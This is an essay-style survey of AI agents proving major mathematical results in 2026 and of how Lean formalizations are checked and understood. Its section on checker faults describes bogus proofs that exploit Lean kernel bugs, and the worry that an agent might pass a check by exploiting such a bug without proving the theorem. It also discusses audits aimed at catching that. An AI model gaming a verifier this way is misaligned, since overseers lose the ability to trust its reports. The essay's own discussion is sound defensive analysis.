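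*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) constructs a matrix from the zeros in a range of heights. It uses a formula of André Weil's to calculate certain properties of this matrix from the primes, without knowing where the zeros are. It then counts the matrix's positive eigenvalues (eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space in certain directions). A zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in symmetric pairs, and each pair also accounts for at most one.

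Suppose the range contains 1,000 zeros. Using the primes, one can show that the eigenvalues add up to about 1,000 and their squares to about 1,333. A standard inequality then implies that at least 1,000² / 1,333, or about 750, of them are positive. If p pairs of zeros are off the line, at most (1,000 − 2p) + p = 1,000 − p eigenvalues can be positive. So p is at most 250, and at least 500 zeros, or half, are on the line, which already beat the record. A sharper inequality that treats the two kinds of zero separately gives two thirds, and a better choice of matrix gives 67.25%.

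The information about primes came from human work. Hugh Montgomery used it in 1973 to prove a related two-thirds theorem, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians later showed that the calculation with primes does not need this assumption, and two of them, Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya, asked what would follow if one could remove it from the rest of Montgomery's proof. Claude contributed the linear algebra that made it possible to remove the assumption there.

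According to Anthropic, the work began when Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. In a second session, one instance of Claude coordinated about sixty others by writing their instructions. The two sessions together produced 31 million output tokens, and the second included 2,400 shell commands and hundreds of Python scripts.

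Claude later classified the sixty launches from the logs, in Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*:

| What the agent turned out to be for | Launches |
|---|---|
| Core ideas of the proof | 2 |
| Attempts on the Riemann hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Refereeing and checking | 13 |
| Other results | 7 |
| Useful to the paper but not to its proof | 6 |
| Literature review and writing | 2 |

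This account, which no human edited, describes mistakes in unusual detail. The coordinator had asked one agent to find an upper bound on the number of negative eigenvalues. The agent found that its matrices had none, which made the planned method useless, so it counted the positive ones instead and arrived at one half. The coordinator thought this was probably wrong and sent it to referees with instructions to find the error. Sumner then wrote "Push it to 2/3". The coordinator assigned this to another agent and recommended a technique that did not work. The agent's numerical experiments contradicted an assumption in its instructions, and it found the sharper inequality about three hours after it started. Sumner's messages set the direction at important moments but contained almost no mathematics that the proof used.

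The second session lasted 54 hours, spread over three days. Anthropic did not disclose the cost.

### Navier–Stokes with an outside force (September)

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f.

The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid with velocity u. The right-hand side is the sum of the push from differences in pressure p, the friction due to the viscosity ν, and any outside force f. Each piece of fluid must also keep its volume. Friction smooths out differences in velocity, but the moving fluid also carries its own velocity along, which can concentrate these differences. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense. It remained unclear whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

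Conservation of energy does not rule out a fluid reaching unlimited speeds in a shrinking region. If a vortex shrinks to half its size in every direction while its speed doubles, its energy per unit of volume quadruples but its volume falls to an eighth, so its total energy halves.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving the problem by proving any one of four statements. Under A and B, flows without an outside force always stay smooth, while under C and D, some flow with a smooth outside force breaks down. Each pair has one version for infinite space and one for space that repeats periodically. OpenAI's agents proved C and D using a fluid that starts at rest and develops the narrowing vortex described earlier.

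Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had made a version of the Euler equations blow up, but with a rough force.

OpenAI's researchers left the mathematical steps to the agents but made several decisions that probably affected the result. They started on 1 September by assigning groups of agents to all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, blow-up for the Euler equations without a force, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with other groups. Partway through, they switched to a version of the model with more training. The agents could run code and read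 a stored copy of the internet.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's announcement, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million.

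How much credit the agents deserve is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and in August they obtained blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from their work, and whether their private material in Codex played a role. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before they published it, and that the proofs differ significantly. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped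 improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

The official problem includes the versions with a force, so OpenAI needed no inside information to try them. But OpenAI says it would not have started when it did without the rumour, and believing that somebody has already succeeded is a good reason to keep paying for a search. The dispute concerns only the last step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

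Alpöge and Buckmaster's stronger result of 20 November needs no outside force, so it better answers the question of whether a fluid left to itself can break down.

### The Riemann hypothesis (November)

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that assumed the hypothesis, all of which now hold unconditionally. The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis about functions similar to the zeta function.

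Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, which the Lean and Mathlib organisations certified the next day. There was no written paper, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the full argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. The best short description of the idea is in Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

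Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who around 1970 found an elementary way to prove bounds on the number of solutions of equations modulo a prime. These bounds are the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for such equations. Suppose an equation has N solutions, and someone constructs a non-zero polynomial of degree D that has a zero repeated m times at each solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so N is at most D/m.

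Mathematicians can check that a zero of a polynomial is repeated by differentiating the polynomial. A similar check for the ordinary primes is hard to find, because it would require something like differentiating whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude's substitute is a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates an extra repetition of a zero. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts to study the primes up to X, which means a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge says this is the suggestion most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

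Besides encouraging Claude, he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right analogous situation for the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, and ends 41 days later with the generalised hypothesis. The number of agents, the number of tokens and the cost are not disclosed.

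### VP differs from VNP (November)

The determinant of a table with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both are sums of n! products, each with one entry from every row and every column. The only difference is that half the products in the determinant have a minus sign. When n is 20 there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a computer can find the determinant in roughly n³ steps, or a few thousand, because adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant. The permanent lacks this property, and the best known methods for computing it take about 2ⁿ steps.

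In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that have such a method. VNP contains both VP and the permanent, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the two classes are equal only if the permanent is in VP.

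Anthropic released a proof that they differ on 23 November, and OpenAI released another about four hours later. Aaronson (2026) compares the bounds in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Ignoring an unspecified constant, Anthropic's bound is 2 to the power (log₂ n)^(4/3), which equals n to the power (log₂ n)^(1/3). The exponent of n is 2 when n is 256 and 3 when n is about 134 million. This exponent grows very slowly but without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound grows more slowly, and both are far below 2ⁿ. In August, OpenAI had published a bound of about n² log log n, which is smaller than n³.

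Two AI companies announced proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, but neither disclosed how many agents, tokens or hours it used, or what the work cost. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude discovered Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced 73,000 lines of Lean, while researchers helped with the presentation. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, and that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques.

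Something both companies needed, most likely better models, had probably just become available, as happened when several groups were close to proving the four colour theorem at once. Four hours is probably too short to find, write up and formalise a proof like this, so OpenAI had likely started before Anthropic's release, although a rumour could again have prompted one company to follow the other.

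### Code, papers and parallel search

| | Unit distances | Zeta zeros | Navier–Stokes with a force | Riemann hypothesis | VP ≠ VNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the problem | 80 years | 84 years since Selberg's theorem | 92 years since Leray's | 167 years | 47 years |
| Earlier human ideas | Class field towers | Montgomery's calculation with primes | Blow-up with a rough force | Stepanov's method, theta lifts | Valiant's algebraic classes |
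| Human guidance | None reported | Encouragement and a target | Moving agents and sharing findings | An expert chose the approach | Help with presentation, for Anthropic's proof |
| Tools | Not disclosed | Code and papers | Code and stored web pages | Lean; others not disclosed | Lean; others not disclosed |
| Agents | Not disclosed | About 60 in the second session | About 10,000 at once | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
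| Output tokens | Not disclosed | 31 million | 130 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Time | Not disclosed | 54 hours for the second session | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | About six weeks | Not disclosed |
| Cost | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Several million dollars | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

None of these results needed a measurement of the physical world, so they all fit the measurement claim.

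The computation claim is harder to test, because only the zeta logs show what the models used programs for. The final proof contains no long calculation, but numerical experiments led one agent to drop a false assumption, and the referees used them to look for counterexamples. The coordinator also told most of its research agents to test their ideas on functions for which the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis is false, since any argument that would also prove the hypothesis for those functions must be wrong. Without code, Claude might have found the same theorem after more false starts. For Navier–Stokes, the proof with a force is analytical, but the stronger theorem without a force still depends on a calculation that no person could do by hand.

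Claude's agents downloaded 54 papers, mainly to check whether anyone had already published the result. The agent that reached one half had no internet access, but it recalled a relevant theorem from 2024 and named its four authors. A model reads much of the literature during training, so a download log misses most of what it draws on. This broad knowledge probably helped a great deal with the unit distance and zeta problems, where the main ingredients had been in print for years but nobody had combined them. Deligne similarly used Rankin's method decades after it was published.

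Parallel search can clearly save time. Spread evenly over 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens is 13 million each, or about 41 per second for 88 hours. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed about a century to produce as many tokens. Many of those tokens would have gone to dead ends and repeated ideas, so a single well-directed agent might have needed much less time.

The results give little support to the proportionality claim. The first zeta session ran about a thousand short-lived agents, and none of the ideas it left behind contributed to the theorem. The second succeeded with about sixty, and the two agents that supplied the core ideas worked for about seven hours combined, though they benefited from that session's earlier failures, one of which suggested the eigenvalue approach. The Navier–Stokes result used roughly 4,200 times as many tokens as the zeta theorem, but it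 may not have needed that many, because OpenAI did not report trying the same problem with fewer agents. Making its 88 hours of searching 100 times faster would have made the whole project only about six times faster, cutting it from 105 hours to about 18, because the work in Lean would still have taken 17.

### The failures behind the successes

People wrote about these five results because they succeeded, so the results can't show how often such efforts fail or what a success consumes on average. OpenAI's September announcement gives a partial idea. The agents used about 170 billion of their 300 billion tokens, more than half, on problems other than Navier–Stokes, including every other open Millennium problem. They solved the Euler problem, but the announcement reports no solution to any Millennium problem other than Navier–Stokes.

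The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis differs from earlier problems because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously capable AI. With earlier results, one could suspect that AI had solved the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Forecasters had not expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until about 2035. His argument is a good answer to the suspicion that companies choose their targets afterwards, but it doesn't establish how many attempts on the hypothesis failed first. One of these was Anthropic's August attempt, which the company announced only after the attempt had unexpectedly produced the two-thirds theorem.

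## Formalization projects and how long it takes to check mathematics

OpenAI's agents took 17 hours to translate their Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and check it. People who formalized famous theorems themselves usually took years, even when the proof was already decades old.

| Project | Dates | Who did the work | The machine's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | 2000–2005 | Georges Gonthier, at first with Benjamin Werner | Colouring calculations |
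| Kepler conjecture | 2003–2014 | Thomas Hales and about 20 others | Numerical inequalities |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | December 2020 to July 2022 | Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz and other volunteers | Small steps |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | Three weeks in late 2023 | Terence Tao and about 20 volunteers | Small steps |
| Equational Theories Project | September 2024 to April 2025 | Tao and several dozen volunteers | Most of 22 million questions |
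| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days in August 2026 | Claude agents, building on earlier human work | Nearly everything |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | 17 hours in September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Nearly everything |

### Formal proofs written by people

Twelve referees spent about four years reviewing Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of the computer calculations. Hales therefore started work on a formal proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof took about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long.

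Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem is much shorter, at roughly 60,000 lines. He wrote the reducibility calculation as a program inside the proof assistant Coq and proved the program correct, so anyone who trusts Coq's kernel can trust the calculation. Jiang and colleagues note that both projects needed substantial expert work on specifications, libraries and maintenance as well as on the proofs.

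Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, and Dustin Clausen proved a theorem that was meant to support a new foundation for parts of analysis. In a challenge that Lean (2026) quotes, Scholze asked for a formal proof because he still had small doubts about theirs. He recalled that the proof had preoccupied him for much of 2019 and nearly driven him mad. Volunteers checked the part that worried him most in about six months and the rest a year later, confirming that the theorem was correct.

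Formalizing the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture went much faster, taking three weeks. One version of the conjecture concerns a set of binary strings, added digit by digit with 1 + 1 counted as 0. If adding pairs from the set produces few new strings, then a few shifted copies of a highly regular set cover the original set. Tao and three colleagues proved this in November 2023. Tao's team split the proof into small lemmas and drew a graph of which ones depended on which, so that a volunteer could prove one lemma without understanding the others. Leonardo de Moura told the Simons Foundation that the mathematician in such a project resembles a program manager, while people around the world "fill the holes". The proof was also short, and Mathlib already contained much of what it needed, so the three weeks do not show that people had become hundreds of times faster at formalization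 since Hales.

### Twenty-two million questions about equations

Tao's next project had far more theorems, most of them much easier. It concerned tables like a multiplication table, but with any rule for combining two elements x and y into x ◇ y. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times. The goal was to determine, for each pair of laws, whether every table that obeys the first also obeys the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

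A single operation table can show that one law does not imply another. For example, let the elements be rock, paper and scissors, and let x ◇ y be the winner. The order doesn't matter, so x ◇ y = y ◇ x. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock. So the law x ◇ y = y ◇ x does not imply (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z).

To answer yes, someone has to derive the second law from the first. Suppose that x ◇ y = (y ◇ y) ◇ x always holds, and write x² for x ◇ x. Replacing y with x gives x² = x² ◇ x. Applying the law to x² ◇ x gives x² ◇ x², so x² = x² ◇ x². Then

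y ◇ x = x² ◇ y = y² ◇ x² = x² ◇ y² = y² ◇ x = x ◇ y,

so this law does imply that the order doesn't matter.

The volunteers used programs to find most of the proofs and refutations. There are 19,683 possible tables with three elements and about 4.3 billion with four, and small tables like these refuted most of the false implications. Automated provers such as Vampire, which search for chains of substitutions like the one above, found most of the derivations. Volunteers wrote software to convert the output into Lean. They also used some answers to deduce others. If law A implies B and B implies C, for example, then A implies C. About 10,700 direct proofs were therefore enough to settle all 8.2 million true implications, and about 587,000 direct refutations settled the 13.9 million false ones. Language models helped with code but did little of the mathematics.

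After about three weeks, fewer than a thousand questions were left. Many were false implications that no finite table refutes, so volunteers had to construct infinite tables. In a finite set, a rule that never sends two elements to the same place must reach every element, but this can fail in an infinite set. For example, adding 1 to every whole number from 0 upwards never gives 0. One method of constructing an infinite table fills it in entry by entry, with a proof that some choice always keeps the law intact. The group had arguments for the last cases in December 2024 and Lean proofs in April 2025, so less than 0.005% of the questions took up most of the project's seven months. Lean's own timeline says the whole project was completed in December 2025. One question about finite tables was still open when the participants published their results.

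### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, with £1 million in funding for five years. He planned only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s in that time. The work also needed large theories that Mathlib lacked. In a post that skybrian-links quotes, Buzzard recalls that formalizing global class field theory "seemed like a fantasy" in 2025. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formalization of the unit distance counterexample that assumed only the axioms of mathematics, and Buzzard changed his mind about what was possible.

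Claude began formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 7 August and finished on the evening of 17 August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the result contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Human staff sometimes suggested priorities, but the only mathematics or Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

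Claude's first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of what they had already proved and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded on a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of statements much like the one Tao's volunteers used. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the successful run used about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that those tokens would cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model, or about $10 per theorem. This estimate probably excludes the failed attempts.

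The agents also reviewed each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last evening, one had approved a lemma that in effect allowed cancelling a number r, so that two maps would be equal whenever r times one equalled r times the other. Another agent objected that some non-zero points on an elliptic curve become zero when multiplied by r, so two maps can differ by such a point and still agree after multiplication. The first agent admitted its mistake about an hour and a half before the proof was finished. The agents' forecasts of how long the work would take were less reliable. On the tenth day, Claude finished a step in just over two hours that the agents had expected to take weeks.

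Comparing Claude's eleven days with Buzzard's five years is a little unfair to Buzzard. Claude followed a published exposition from the 1990s, adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one, and proved several deep theorems only in the cases it needed. Buzzard is formalizing a more modern proof and has promised to add its foundations to Mathlib. Mathlib would not accept Claude's code in its current form. It also does not accept reviews by AI, and it already has about 3,000 open submissions, more than 600 of them in the active review queue. Before any of this, Buzzard put the odds that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%, and he wrote on his blog that the formalization "adds nothing" to the mathematics. But it does show that AI can now formalize thousands of pages of research.

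In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper, almost 8,000 times the 17 hours AI took. He starts from a 2005 estimate that one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a 40-hour week to formalize, and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. The factor of 20 is a guess, and Hales's experience suggests it is too high. His proof had about 300 pages of text and took roughly 40,000 hours to formalize, or about 130 per page. At that rate the Navier–Stokes paper would need about 22,000 hours. Also, the 17 hours are elapsed time for many agents, which is not comparable with hours of one person's labour. A commenter on Cook's post puts the computing cost at $1 million to $2 million, without giving a source, and if that is right, AI saved far more time than money.

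### How the Riemann proof passed in a day

People had a strong reason to check the Riemann proof of 20 November quickly, and no readable paper to referee. Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of them:

1. *Is the formal statement correct?* Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. Besides the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, it excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is infinite and Mathlib has to assign it an arbitrary value.
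2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* A theorem called "riemannHypothesis" could state anything. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that used only Mathlib and contained only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly this.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. They read an exported file that contained no runnable code, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

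Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logs the checks he ran at MIT. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, since altering Mathlib could change the definition of "zeta function". The exported proof was about 62 gigabytes. The checker nanoda accepted it in under 28 minutes, and a newer one, con-leche, in 3 minutes 15 seconds. Another checker stopped on five files because their calculations exceeded its default limit, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

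The blog post Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions critics who found that some definitions inside the proof were vacuous. These definitions might make the argument harder to understand, but they do not invalidate the theorem, because its final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions. The proof's own definitions only have to help derive that statement.

The day of checking also doesn't include the years Mathlib's contributors spent on the definitions, or the time Claude took to write every step in Lean. Some formal proofs are also inconvenient to check. According to Xena, Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, and had to borrow a machine from Anthropic with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

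### Faults in the checkers

These checks mattered because people had found several serious faults in Lean that summer. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin discovered with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it relied on a bug that the developers fixed on 28 July, an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported it. The August notes for Lean 4.33.0 list further repairs, including one for another bug that could affect the recommended tool for comparing statements.

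Accidental errors will rarely get past two checkers at once, but someone who deliberately searches for faults can combine them, so running a second checker is a weaker defence than it appears. Nanoda did not have the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", but it had an unrelated one, and Lean's developers report that Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both. In another case, described in Lean's notes, nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel.

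Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, attributes the sudden run of discoveries to AI models, which had become very good at finding bugs. Another worry was that an agent might cheat by exploiting a bug instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an agent do this unless asked to. Buzzard checked the Fermat proof for cheating anyway. He had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned, which set up a harmless shortcut.

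Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. His first design used set theory to justify every step. Each Lean expression stands for a set, and a proof of a statement is a member of the set that the statement stands for. A false statement stands for the empty set, so no proof of it can exist. If each step of the checker respects these relations, the checker cannot accept a false theorem. Justifying every step was too slow in practice. Con-leche instead comes with a general proof of its soundness, so it does not have to justify its steps again on each run. A second checker, con-ron, also has such a proof.

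Both proofs assume that set theory is consistent, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because of Gödel's second theorem. Relying on the checker also means trusting whatever checked the soundness proof, and the compiler that turns the checker into a working program. The concern about the compiler is practical, since the string-slicing fault that Trail of Bits found was a mismatch between a logical definition and its compiled code. Still, a verified checker removes the most likely source of error, a programming mistake in the checker itself.

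### What a sound checker cannot decide

Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean like this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

It compiles and looks right, but Lean's natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Buzzard uses a similar example in his four questions. Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would quickly find this mistake. A statement that is true but irrelevant is more dangerous, because it can pass every check. The website PostQuantum examined a company's claim to have proved several Millennium problems in Lean. One of the theorems, whose name mentions Hodge, shows that combining the lists 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1 in a certain way gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. This is correct, but it describes one particular shape, while the Hodge conjecture is about infinitely many.

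A program cannot prove that a formal statement matches an idea that exists only in words. It can prove that two formal statements are equivalent, but if people write the idea formally to allow that comparison, the program cannot prove that their new statement matches the idea either.

AI can still help by reading both versions and giving an opinion. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a separate agent when formalizing two research papers on Erdős problems. This agent had to approve the main statements before other agents could start proving lemmas. The system then proved all seven target theorems, and 258 lemmas and theorems in total, while a commercial single-agent system failed on both papers after tens of hours. Such a reviewer reduces wasted work, but its verdict is a judgement that can be wrong, as a person's can.

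The amount of reading needed to check a formal statement also varies widely. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a couple of lines long and uses definitions that many people have tested. Stating the Hodge conjecture requires over 10,000 lines of new definitions. In autumn 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the exceptional groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it.

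This is good evidence against some errors. If a faulty definition left out one of the 26 exceptional groups, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false. But a definition that let in too many groups could make the theorem easier to prove, and a person would have to notice that error.

### Masullo's 940 pages

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a young Stanford mathematician, that claimed to prove the same hypothesis without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI models were pointing out problems within hours. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reviewing the manuscript for months, according to Number 10, and said it was still undergoing major revision.

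About ninety people and their coding agents then formalized the draft in a public project. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, writes that by the end of November they had found 293 statements that were false as printed. These errors may be less serious than the number suggests, because a statement can be false as printed if the author forgot to exclude zero, as in the Fermat example, and fixing that may take only a minute. The more serious finding was that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Unless Masullo can prove that step independently, he has assumed what he set out to prove. Alpöge's proof shows that the hypothesis is true, which makes the step true as well, so no search for a counterexample could have exposed the problem.

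McBurnett considers this refereeing faster and deeper than any journal could manage. The ninety volunteers, who used AI agents, far outnumbered the twelve referees who spent four years on Hales's proof. But few manuscripts attract that many readers, and these volunteers had an unusual reason to look, because the draft appeared on the same day as a proof that Lean could check.

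## Surveys and testimony on human understanding as the slow step

The Lean community certified the Riemann proof within a day, but nobody could learn from the certificate why the hypothesis is true. The pace of establishing theorems increased enormously in 2026, but the growth of mathematicians' understanding may have sped up much less, because people cannot read and think much faster than they used to.

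### Tao's five stages

In an essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Tao asks what mathematicians want when they set out to solve problems. He starts with the simplest goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and adds a requirement whenever he finds a way to meet the goal without achieving much. Wrong proofs would meet the first version, so somebody also has to check them. A correct proof that nobody can follow would meet the second version. He ends up with five stages:

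| Stage | What happens | How far Tao thinks AI can speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone finds a proof | A great deal |
| Verification | Someone checks it | A great deal, with proof assistants |
| Exposition | Someone explains it clearly | Mixed results so far, likely to improve |
| Acceptance | Other mathematicians absorb it and use it | Authors and their tools can only encourage it |
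| Canonicalization | It enters the standard theory, in its natural generality and with its best proof | Least of all |

Tao calls the work after verification "proof digestion". He considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage. Many applications become feasible only once mathematicians have fully digested a theory. AI models also learned their mathematics largely from the textbooks and standard theories that this process produced.

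The later stages depend on people partly because a reader has to do some of the work. When people write up a proof, they usually leave signs of what they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and these show readers where to slow down. An AI model can remove these signs when it polishes the text, which makes the proof easy to read but hard to learn from. Tao recalls writing frustrated notes on a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought out more of them.

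Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce. Suppose mathematicians can digest 100 important proofs a year and AI starts to produce 1,000. After five years, 4,500 proofs are waiting. Tao expects backlogs like this at every stage after the first, and Avigad (2026) says in *The Future of Mathematics* that AI-generated content is already overwhelming journals and the main preprint server. The example overstates the problem, because nobody has to digest every proof. Mathematicians will probably learn more by choosing the best 100 out of 1,000 than by taking whatever 100 they can get.

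Mathematicians also have little incentive to digest proofs, since most of the credit goes to whoever finds one first. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls announcing his best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a talk and never writing it down. Tao wants to shift credit towards digestion. Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggests more specifically in *If math is more than proof* that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit much as a proof of an open problem has.

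### Thurston's view of progress

Tao's argument builds on a 1994 essay by the Fields medallist William Thurston, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, which replied to Jaffe and Quinn's warning about results without proof. As Collas (2026) recounts, Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem came from people's desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about its correctness.

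In the 1970s Thurston proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the subject, although plenty of questions remained. He concluded that they had wanted understanding more than answers. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into helping others learn to think as he did. This is only his own account of why they left, but it suggests that proving theorems very quickly can slow a field down.

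Something similar may be happening again. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) reports that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field of research.

### Shortening and explaining the Riemann proof

The weeks after 20 November were a natural experiment in how mathematicians digest a proof. Alpöge had released 17 million lines of Lean without a paper, and only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained a comment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke, and that the real figure is about 60,000.

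Volunteers first tried to shorten the code by deleting everything the final theorem did not use. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this would have removed at most about 8%, and that the reduced version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the proof. Most of the rest builds the tools this argument needs, including many well-established theories missing from Lean's library.

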